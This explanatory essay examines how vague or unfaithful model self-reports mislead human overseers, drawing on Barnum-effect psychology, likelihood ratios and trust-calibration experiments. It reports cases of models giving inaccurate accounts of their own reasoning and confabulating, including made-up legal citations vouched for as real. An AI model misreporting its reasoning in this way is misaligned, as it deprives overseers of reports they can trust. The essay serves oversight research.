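# How vague model self-reports and explanations mislead human overseers

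## What makes a model's account of itself vague, and why an overseer should care

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a language model as an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. An overseer is a person who has to decide whether to trust such a model, correct it or restrict what it may do. Overseers often ask the model itself why it gave an answer, what it would do in some situation, or what is going on inside it. Any statement a model makes about itself is a self-report. Self-reports are appealing largely because they are easy to collect and read. Some carry real information about the model, but others that look much like them can be so general that almost any model could have produced them about almost any decision.

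Suppose an overseer in a purchasing office asks a model to compare two suppliers, A and B. The model recommends A. The overseer mentions a preference for B and asks again, and the model recommends B. When the overseer asks why the answer changed, the model replies, "I weighed several factors." The overseer then asks which factor made the difference, and the model replies, "I switched because you preferred B."

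A model's statement is vague if the model is about as likely to make it whether or not the thing the overseer wants to know is true. "I weighed several factors" is vague in this sense when the overseer wants to know whether the stated preference swayed the model, though the statement may be true. People readily accept vague statements as accurate and specific, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A vague statement that readers accept in this way is a Barnum statement.

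### Reasons, forecasts and inner states

The supplier question calls for an explanation, which is a self-report that gives reasons for one particular output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes several forms an explanation can take. A model may list the input words that mattered most, describe a change to the input that would have altered its answer, or write out a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Chains of thought tend to improve accuracy on hard problems, and readers are inclined to treat them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

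Other questions are about future conduct, such as whether the model would give in when a user pushes back, misuse a tool, or lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) explains why developers want such forecasts. Direct tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet in use, and long tasks involving tools or several parties are expensive to stage. Asking the model is cheaper, but in the paper's experiments it was a poor substitute for testing, because the forecasts mostly reflected how AI assistants behave in general and had little to do with the model giving them.

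Descriptions of inner states are harder still to check, since the overseer cannot see the thing described. A model turns the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in the brain. A model can say something correct about its insides without inspecting its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the design behind most current language models). The description is accurate, but the model produces it because of its training. Developers can instil a sentence like that through fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data after the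 initial training. Ordinary training text also includes many examples of people introspecting, so a model can learn to sound introspective whether or not it is.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a model's self-report has nothing to draw on. When a model explains an earlier answer, it runs again, choosing one word after another to satisfy the new request. If that second run has no information about how the answer arose, the explanation cannot reflect it. The argument is valid, but it depends on that condition, and later experiments count against the strong conclusion. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models' own explanations helped observers predict the models' behaviour, and helped more than explanations written by other models. Lindsey planted concepts in the activations of two Claude models,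 which under the best settings detected and correctly named them about 20% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for this kind of privileged access as mixed. An overseer therefore has no grounds for dismissing all self-reports, but little reason to accept any single one without checking it.

### Plausible, faithful and informative

Three properties of a self-report are easy to confuse. A self-report is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches what drove the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished these two properties and warned that researchers kept conflating them. Their worst case was a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. A self-report is informative if it changes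 what a rational reader should believe about this model or this case.

Each property can occur without the others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the Claude models adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the results combine to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It is probably uninformative too, because Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and if so, it would give the same explanation however it computed the sum.

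A model might explain its choice of supplier with the sentence "My answer came from arithmetic on long lists of numbers." This explanation is minimally faithful, but few readers would accept it as a reason, and it is equally true of every answer the model has given.

Jacovi and Goldberg used an imagined system to show that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful at all. The system explains a model's answers by highlighting the words that supposedly mattered, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A highlighted comma is not a convincing reason for an answer, and it played no special part in the model's reasoning. It is still informative, because a reader who knows the pattern can infer from it that the answer is wrong.

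Most useful explanations are both faithful and informative. Mayne and colleagues make informativeness part of faithfulness. On their principle, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The two are still worth distinguishing, because an explanation can match the model's process so coarsely that nobody could predict anything from it, as is often true of "I weighed several factors." For a related reason, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process and so leaves something out.

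Reading an explanation carefully cannot replace testing it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers can judge only whether it is plausible, and their judgment depends on what they know. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor would spot flawed reasoning. They also observe that an explanation can be faithful when the answer is wrong. If the model misread supplier A's price and its explanation cites the misread price, the explanation accurately shows where the bad recommendation came from.

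### How much a statement should move an overseer

Expert witnesses face the same difficulty with words. *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) compares ways of reporting a footwear mark found at a crime scene. One expert may write that the mark "could have come from" the suspect's shoe, which is true but would be equally true of any other shoe with a matching sole. Another may write that the findings strongly support the view that this shoe, rather than an unknown one, left the mark. Ambiguous wording like the first expert's has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

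The forensic remedy is to ask how much more probable the observation would be if one proposition were true than if its rival were. For a self-report, the observation is the statement itself:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

To update a belief, the overseer converts its probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more informative the statement is.

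In the supplier case, suppose the overseer initially puts the probability that the stated preference influenced the model at 20% (odds of 0.25). Suppose the explanation "I weighed several factors" appears in 90% of cases where a preference influenced the model and in 90% of cases where none did. In response to the follow-up question, suppose "I switched because you preferred B" appears in 50% of cases where it is true and 5% of cases where it is false. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others.

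| What the model replies | Chance if swayed | Chance if not swayed | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I weighed several factors" | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.20 |
| "I switched because you preferred B" | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.71 |
| Follow-up reply without that admission | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 changed answers, the user's preference swayed 200. The explanation "I weighed several factors" follows 180 of those and 720 of the other 800, so the preference was at work in 180 of the 900 cases where the overseer sees it, or 20%. An admission that the preference played a part follows 100 of the 200 and 40 of the 800, so 100 of the 140 admissions are true, or 71%. When admissions track the truth, the absence of one is also evidence. As the last row shows, it should lower the overseer's suspicion from 20% to about 12%.

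The difference affects what the overseer does next. Suppose an overseer would redo the comparison if the chance of undue influence exceeded 50%. They would redo it after the admission but not after "I weighed several factors", however reassuring or evasive that reply sounded. The vague reply cannot change the decision, but the overseer may come away feeling that they have checked for undue influence.

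Whether a statement is vague in this sense depends on when the model produces it, and its wording is an unreliable guide to that. Suppose fine-tuning had taught the model to confess to flattery whenever a user expresses a view, so that "I switched because you preferred B" appeared 50% of the time whether or not it was true. The sentence would be as specific as before, but the ratio would be 1. An overseer who still assumed a ratio of 10 would put the probability that the statement was true at 71%, when it should have stayed at 20%. Numerical self-reports can be vague in the same way. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of several subjects, and it forecast 0% every time. Because the forecast never varied, an overseer could not use it to find the subjects where the model gives way. In the case they illustrate, the same question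 about "a capable AI assistant" also produced 0%.

A statement can also be vague on one question and informative on another. "I considered price and delivery time" does little to show whether the user's preference mattered, but it might help an overseer find out whether the model looked at the warranty terms. So the overseer has to specify the claim and its rival before working out a ratio.

The ratio is not the probability that the claim is true. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against confusing the two, an error known as the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy. The probability also depends on the other evidence about the model. If the overseer had started with a belief of 0.02, the same admission, with the same ratio of 10, would have raised it only to about 0.17.

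### Vagueness, falsehood and honest uncertainty

A specific explanation can still be wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. This explanation was clear enough for a reader to predict that the model would also continue straight if the genders were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved into the men.

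Some specific falsehoods are confabulations, meaning they have no basis in the thing they describe. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation of which their tools could find no trace. Sarkar recounts a more serious example, in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

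That reply was false, but it named a place to look, and a search there would have exposed it. GPT-5.2's principle was also testable, and one further question refuted it. A specific falsehood can do more damage than a vague statement while the overseer believes it, because it moves belief in the wrong direction, but it can be tested. By contrast, no later behaviour would contradict "I weighed several factors", so the absence of contradictions is no evidence that it is true.

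Honest uncertainty is different. Suppose the model had replied, "I can't tell whether your preference affected my answer." If that is accurate, the overseer has learned that further questions are unlikely to help and that the evidence must come from elsewhere. The obvious next step is to rerun the comparison without the preference, which is the idea behind formal tests of faithfulness. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly says that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers" when a court invites experts to go beyond what their science supports.

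An overseer therefore needs to respond differently to each kind of answer. If the reply is vague, the overseer needs to ask a narrower question, one that the model would answer differently if the facts were different. If the model makes a specific claim, the overseer needs to check it and, if it fails the check, give less weight to similar claims from the same model. If the model honestly admits that it doesn't know, the overseer needs other evidence. Penalising that admission like a vague reply gives developers a reason to train the model out of making it, which leaves the model confidently inventing answers instead.

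Admissions of ignorance can also be vague. If a model attaches "I can't be certain about my own reasoning" to every answer, the disclaimer doesn't help an overseer tell when the model is actually uncertain. To be useful, the disclaimer has to depend on whether the model is actually ignorant. Anthropic found a mechanism roughly like this for facts about the world. By default, Claude declines to answer for lack of information, but internal signals that mark a name as familiar switch off that default. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The mechanism sometimes misfires when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes up an answer.

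## Experiments on how people judge statements that carry no information

A vague statement misleads an overseer only if the overseer thinks it is informative. Decades before AI systems could answer questions about themselves, psychologists were measuring how readily people make this mistake, mostly by giving them descriptions of their own character. Later experiments used empty reasons, technical vocabulary and the output of AI systems.

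### One sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes meeting a night-club graphologist who said that his way of reading character from handwriting was scientific and offered his clients' agreement with the readings as proof. Forer, a psychologist, replied that a colleague could get the same agreement blindfolded. He called this kind of evidence personal validation, which means testing an inference about a person by asking that person whether it is right. If the inference is true of nearly everybody, the person's agreement is useless as evidence for the method.

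Forer demonstrated this on his introductory psychology class. The students had asked to take his personality test, which covered hobbies, reading and ambitions, and 39 of them filled it in. A week later he gave each student a typed sketch with the student's name on it. Apart from the names, the sketches were identical. Each contained 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz scheduled for the same day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody could read a neighbour's copy.

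The students rated both the test and the sketch from 0 to 5, then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Forer asked who thought the test had done a good job, and almost every hand went up. He then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar in their own sketch. The hands all went up again, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

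Sixteen students rated the sketch 5 and another 18 rated it 4, for an average of 4.26. They rated the test itself 4.31 on average, with only one rating below 4. But every student would have received the same sketch whatever they had written on the test, so none of its statements was evidence of what the test had detected (each had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1).

On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements about themselves, and many of those they accepted were probably true. All but one agreed that they tended to be self-critical, while only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". Their mistake was to infer from true statements that the test worked. Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but their ratings of the test had no significant relation to the number they accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five statements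 and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. An overseer who accepts a vague self-report could make the same mistake and come to trust self-reports in general, which would do more damage than a mistaken belief about one answer.

The overall marks also did not reflect the students' doubts. Only two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch full marks had declined to accept one or more. Forer concluded that overall verdicts are more likely to mislead than judgments of individual statements. This is a reason for overseers to judge a self-report claim by claim.

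This was a classroom demonstration with no control group, and the students' own instructor vouched for the test. No student received a genuine interpretation, so the ratings can't show whether the students would have preferred one.

### Meehl's clinicians

Meehl (1956) proposed the name "Barnum effect" in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, the text of an address to fellow psychologists in which he criticized clinicians' reports on their patients. He complained that readers learn little from a report that a psychiatric patient finds emotional relationships difficult, since that is true of most such patients. Meehl's colleague Donald Paterson had compared such reports to the manner of the showman P. T. Barnum, and Meehl meant the name as a term of abuse for procedures that seem to succeed because their descriptions are trivial.

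Meehl's definition also covers reports in which safe statements surround one that may be wrong. A reader who finds four sentences correct is inclined to accept the fifth. For example, a model explaining why it chose supplier A could make several remarks that fit any purchase and falsely claim that it had compared the warranties.

His argument rested on base rates, meaning how common a trait is in a group. In one of his examples, only one patient in ten has brain damage, so a positive result is wrong more often than right, even though the test's likelihood ratio is above 5. When almost every patient has a trait, a clinician can confidently report it without looking at the test. The report will usually be correct, but that doesn't show that the test works. A language model makes the same kind of statement when it says "I sometimes make mistakes".

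### What makes people more accepting

Over the next three decades, many researchers repeated Forer's procedure with variations. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the results in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. Most people in these studies rated a general profile as a good or excellent description of themselves.

In 1972 Snyder and Larson told some participants that a profile had been written specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments reproduced the result, while two others found no significant effect, although the trend in both was mostly in the same direction. Model self-reports seem specific by default, because a first-person answer to a question about a particular output looks as if it must be about that output.

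Almost every study that varied the tone of the profile found that people accepted favourable versions more readily. Vanity may not fully explain this, because changing a statement from unfavourable to favourable can also change how many people it is true of.

The source's authority usually has little effect on how people rate a profile. In one study, 57 people who received a profile from a psychologist rated it 4.38 on average, while 79 people who received one from an admittedly inexperienced student rated it 4.05, a difference that was not significant. Other comparisons also found little effect of status. According to Dickson and Kelly, however, people accept unfavourable profiles more readily from someone of high standing. Experiments that attributed the scoring to a computer instead of a person found no significant difference either. These experiments date from the 1970s and 1980s, when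 computers provided test results as printouts, so they are weak evidence about systems that hold conversations.

How people judge a general statement depends on what they are asked. In 1977, Greene asked students whether a general profile was accurate and whether it described them as unique individuals. They said it was accurate but did not capture what was unique about them, and they realised that it would fit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene later compared Barnum profiles with genuine test results and with inverted ones. Students rated the Barnum profiles as the most accurate and the least individual. People can evidently notice that a statement is generic, but they may not consider this until someone raises it. An overseer who asks only "Does this sound right?" is therefore likely to accept a Barnum statement.

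Dickson and Kelly object to calling this gullibility. People accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit them and they have nothing to compare the statements with. That seems right, and it makes the effect harder to correct, since careful self-examination would only confirm the statement. Their review also cites evidence that clients' praise can teach clinicians to prefer general interpretations to accurate, specific ones. Training a model on users' approval of its explanations might create a similar incentive, although none of these experiments tested that.

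Most of the participants were university students, and nearly all of them were judging descriptions of themselves.

### Empty reasons and technical words

Reasons, like descriptions, can be empty. In a 1978 study, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz asked 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier to let them go first (design summarised in Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*). Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or one that Langer and her colleagues called placebic, "because I have to make copies". The placebic reason adds nothing, since anybody who wants to use a photocopier has to make copies. When the favour was small (five pages), 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the placebic reason and 94% with the real one.

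Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) point out in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* that the finding, which people cite against AI explanations, held only when little was at stake. When the favour was bigger, people paid attention, and a real reason persuaded more of them than an empty one. Langer and her colleagues thought that the small request triggered an automatic habit of complying whenever somebody gave a reason. The study also measured compliance, not belief. Someone can let a stranger copy five pages out of politeness without thinking that "because I have to make copies" explains anything. The study had 120 people across six conditions, so each percentage is based on about 20 people on average.

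Technical vocabulary can make an empty explanation feel more complete. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first, people read circular explanations, which only restate what they are meant to explain. One said that some candy gives off light when crushed because crushing it can result in visible light. Another version added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves without supplying the missing mechanism. Adding jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, roughly two fifths of the 1.6-point gap between circular and complete explanations without jargon.

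In explanations that already contained the mechanism, replacing plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Their participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon. They could not have been learning from the terms themselves, because invented words such as "dryholysis" also worked. Deference to experts does not seem to fully explain the effect either, because jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations but raised satisfaction only for the circular ones.

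The researchers also found two exercises that weakened the effect by exposing what the explanations lacked. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that they could answer only if they had read the complete explanation. In another, participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon then dropped by 0.42 points.

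An overseer can use the same approach on a model's explanations. If a model says it chose a supplier because its "attention layers integrated the salient procurement features", the overseer could try to predict from that sentence what the model would recommend if supplier A doubled its price. Being unable to do so would show how little information the sentence contained. However, the participants were laypeople reading about natural science, and an engineer who knows what an attention layer is may be less impressed by such language.

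### Placebic explanations from an app

Eiband and colleagues adapted the photocopier study to software. They invited 30 people with a background in information technology to try a mock-up of a nutrition app and assigned ten to each of three versions. Participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, which the app recommended for lunch.

One version of the app gave no explanations. The second gave placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third described how the app supposedly used the details to work out calorie needs and nutritional values, and showed how certain each recommendation was. Afterwards the participants filled in a questionnaire.

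| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The middle row is the most worrying for oversight. Eight out of ten people felt they had understood the processing, although the placebic explanations contained nothing about it that a user could not have guessed from the task.

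Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and did not test their results for significance. If explanations made no difference to the choice of salad, a split of four against none between two groups of this size would still occur about 9% of the time. The placebic explanation also gave users a reason to choose the salad, because it promised the best result to those who followed the recommendation. Three participants who turned the salad down said they knew that the algorithm promised a better result with it, so this promise may have persuaded some of the four who chose it. The results are a reason to run a larger study. They also support a proposal by Eiband and colleagues that researchers who want to know whether an explanation's content matters should compare it with a placebic explanation as well as with none.

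### Predictions and fortunes from AI

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, came closer to Forer's design by giving people predictions that were not based on anything about them. The 238 participants answered questions about their birth and personality, then played an investment game in which they spread $10,000 of virtual money over ten rounds. Lee told them that an AI system, an astrological analysis and a personality analysis would each use this information to predict how they would invest in future. In fact the predictions were fixed in advance. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

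Each participant rated the three predictions for validity, reliability, usefulness and personalisation. Those who received the favourable version gave significantly higher ratings on all four. Participants were assigned to versions at random, so each was equally likely to receive the favourable prediction whether or not it was true of them, and the likelihood ratio was again 1. Unlike Forer's statements, Lee's predictions were specific enough to be wrong. People can find a text personalised when it is neither tailored to them nor universally true, provided that they like it. Alternatively, many participants may have already thought of themselves as rational and so found the favourable text more accurate.

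People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. Lee calls this "rational superstition", but the correlation is partly a product of the design. Each participant read much the same prediction three times under different labels, so anyone who thought it fitted had reason to rate all three highly. A more telling result is that enjoying analytical thinking and being good at it made no significant difference, whereas paranormal beliefs, positive attitudes to AI and conscientiousness did. Lee did not include genuine predictions for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much higher participants would have rated an informative one.

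Some people ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *Divination by Prompt*. They collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about divination with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. They used a later version of DeepSeek to classify the comments, after checking it against human coders on a sample of 224. About 43% of the entries expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear.

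One interviewee said her boyfriend, who drove carelessly abroad, used to draw tarot cards and ask DeepSeek whether he had been caught. Sometimes the answer was that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket. If no ticket arrived, this answer would seem correct whether or not the police had seen him. The couple thought the model was "incredibly accurate".

Users who doubted the readings often pointed to something specific. One complained that a job offer promised by April 7 had not come by April 8, and others noticed that DeepSeek had drawn up their birth charts incorrectly. Users could spot such errors because the readings included a date or a calculation they could check.

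Users also tested the readings by putting the same question to DeepSeek several times, or to several models, and treating agreement as proof. An overseer might be tempted to do the same. Disagreement is a fair reason for doubt, since contradictory readings can't all be right, but agreement proves much less because models that have learned from similar text can produce the same generic answer about anyone. The 39 copies of Forer's sketch were identical too. If an overseer asks a model three times why it changed its recommendation, and each time it replies that it weighed several factors, the overseer has no more evidence than after the first reply.

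Li and colleagues attribute users' belief that chatbot divination is accurate largely to the Barnum effect and to users' habit of remembering what the chatbot got right. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They had no comparison group, and people who comment on posts about chatbot divination are unlikely to be typical. The 43% is a proportion of entries, some from the same people, so it does not estimate how many users hold this belief.

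### When the emptiness shows

Several experiments found that worthless explanations did not increase people's trust and sometimes reduced it. Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to classify 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with the help of a system. They collected 286 valid responses across nine conditions, which varied the system's accuracy and its explanations. The system was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it highlighted four words that had been decisive for its answer, four random words, or none. The study compared the average trust that participants reported in each condition.

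| System's accuracy | No highlights | Decisive words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Random highlights never raised stated trust, and with the 76% system they lowered it significantly. Accuracy mattered far more than explanation. These results are the clearest evidence against the idea that any explanation will satisfy people.

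Participants' decisions were less reassuring than their answers to the questionnaire about trust. They abandoned a correct answer for the most accurate system's wrong one in 6% of possible cases with no highlighting, 17% with random words highlighted and 36% with decisive words highlighted. These figures are noisy, because the system was right 97% of the time and so gave each person only about one chance to make this mistake, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous. Still, the figures suggest that a questionnaire about trust can miss an effect on decisions, which researchers have since studied more directly.

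In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans.

If a system marks a tweet as offensive and highlights random words such as "the" and "on", readers can see that the explanation is nonsense. The sentences in Eiband and colleagues' app, however, looked like ordinary app text. This difference would reconcile much of the evidence, and it would put vague self-reports among the explanations that mislead, because language models write fluent sentences. It doesn't account for the results of *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), which tested "bogus" explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer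 people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants leaned towards their own intuitions. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and they may be easier to sway on subjects where they have none.

### When the reader is not the subject

The findings on personality sketches don't apply directly to overseers. Forer's students could compare every statement about themselves with their own memories, whereas an overseer is reading about a system whose inner workings are hidden.

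Overseers should be less susceptible than Forer's subjects in one respect. People find a vague personality sketch convincing largely because they recognise themselves in it, but a model's account of how it compared two suppliers isn't about the overseer and doesn't usually flatter them. Forer's average rating of 4.26 therefore doesn't indicate how an overseer would rate a vague self-report. Something like flattery could still sway an overseer who wants to hear that the model is careful, as a buyer or developer might, but these experiments did not test for that.

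Overseers may be less impressed than Forer's students were, but they are also less able to discover a mistake, which probably matters more. The students could reject what didn't fit, and 27 of the 39 declined to accept the line about unrealistic aspirations. Dickson and Kelly report that people often have no trouble telling true from false when feedback about themselves is specific. An overseer has no memories to check against the claim that the model looked at delivery dates first. Without running a separate test, they can judge only whether the claim is plausible, so a confabulation can pass as easily as a Barnum statement. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) identifies misleading explanations as most concerning in such cases, where users can hardly judge whether a system is right.

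Clinicians reading about patients are a closer parallel to overseers, since they too were judging a mind they could not inspect. Meehl gave examples and arithmetic but did not measure how his colleagues rated the reports. A 1976 study by Schroeder and Lesyk, described by Dickson and Kelly, did collect ratings of information value. First-year psychology students saw no difference between a genuine sketch, drawn from a standard personality test, and a Barnum profile. Clinical psychology students rated the genuine one significantly higher for information value and clinical usefulness. Expertise can evidently help, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an overseer, who may know how language models work without knowing which statements are true of nearly all of them.

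None of these researchers gave overseers generic and specific self-reports from a language model and asked them to rate how informative each one was. A useful test would need self-reports whose likelihood ratios the experimenters had already measured. Otherwise, participants who preferred the specific reports might simply prefer confident inventions.

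## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on the right answers

An explanation can please readers or make them feel informed without helping them decide anything. For oversight, it matters more whether people who see the explanation accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Most experiments on this use questions about the world, such as exam questions or health claims. Researchers know the right answers to these questions, so they can count people's mistakes. They can rarely do this when a model describes its own reasons.

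### Measuring trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a model tracks whether the model is right. Measuring it requires comparing how often people accept the model's answers when they are right and when they are wrong. The gap between these two rates shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. An average trust rating can't show this, because people might give high ratings to right and wrong answers alike. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these rates are harder to measure for language models, because their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Most experiments avoid the problem by using questions with one right answer.

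Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The figures below are invented.

| What people see | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Gap | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60 |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60 |
| Answer with an informative explanation | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70 |

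The persuasive explanation raises acceptance by 20 points whether the answer is right or wrong. People trust the model more, but they don't make more correct decisions.

If the model were right 90 times out of 100, the persuasive explanation would instead raise the number of correct decisions from 60 to 76, but only because agreeing more often helps when most answers are right. An overall score can therefore improve even when people accept more of the wrong answers, in this case six out of ten instead of four.

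Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that removes this advantage. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the model's justification. For each group, they calculate the share of answers that raters judge correctly with the justification, then average the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

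Other researchers ask people to rate how likely each answer is to be right. They can then calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In almost all the early studies where explanations from AI systems seemed to improve people's decisions, the system was more accurate than the people it advised and would have done better alone, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. An explanation could therefore improve people's scores just by making them agree with the system more often.

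Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. About 100 people completed each version of a task. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted text in the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT answers.

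On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the invented table. But on the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the system was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

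Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations in their experiment increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources that people could verify reduced reliance on incorrect ones. *PaperTrail* also describes tests of other remedies, such as marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers. These reduced overreliance but did not reliably help people rely on the model when they should.

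In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), before and after seeing a simulated AI fact-checker's verdict. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw poor explanations, which were vague, irrelevant or supported the opposite verdict. A third also saw plausible arguments written by ChatGPT.

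In every group, about 40% to 90% of people moved towards the verdict, depending on the claim. The poor explanations were about as persuasive as no explanation, and the plausible ones were more persuasive on average. On three claims, most people were right before the fact-checker gave the wrong verdict. The majority was still right about all three after seeing only the verdict, and about two of them after poor explanations. After plausible explanations, the majority was wrong about all three.

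Sergeeva and colleagues mixed vague explanations with nonsensical ones, so their results can't show whether vagueness alone does little harm. A fluent but vague self-report is probably closer to the study's plausible arguments. People's stated trust in the fact-checker correlated only weakly with how far they changed their minds, and even more weakly when its explanations were plausible, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires.

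### Longer explanations and greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and PaLM2 from Google. For each question, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Across the experiments, 301 people each read answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

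The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached AUCs of only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had usable information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

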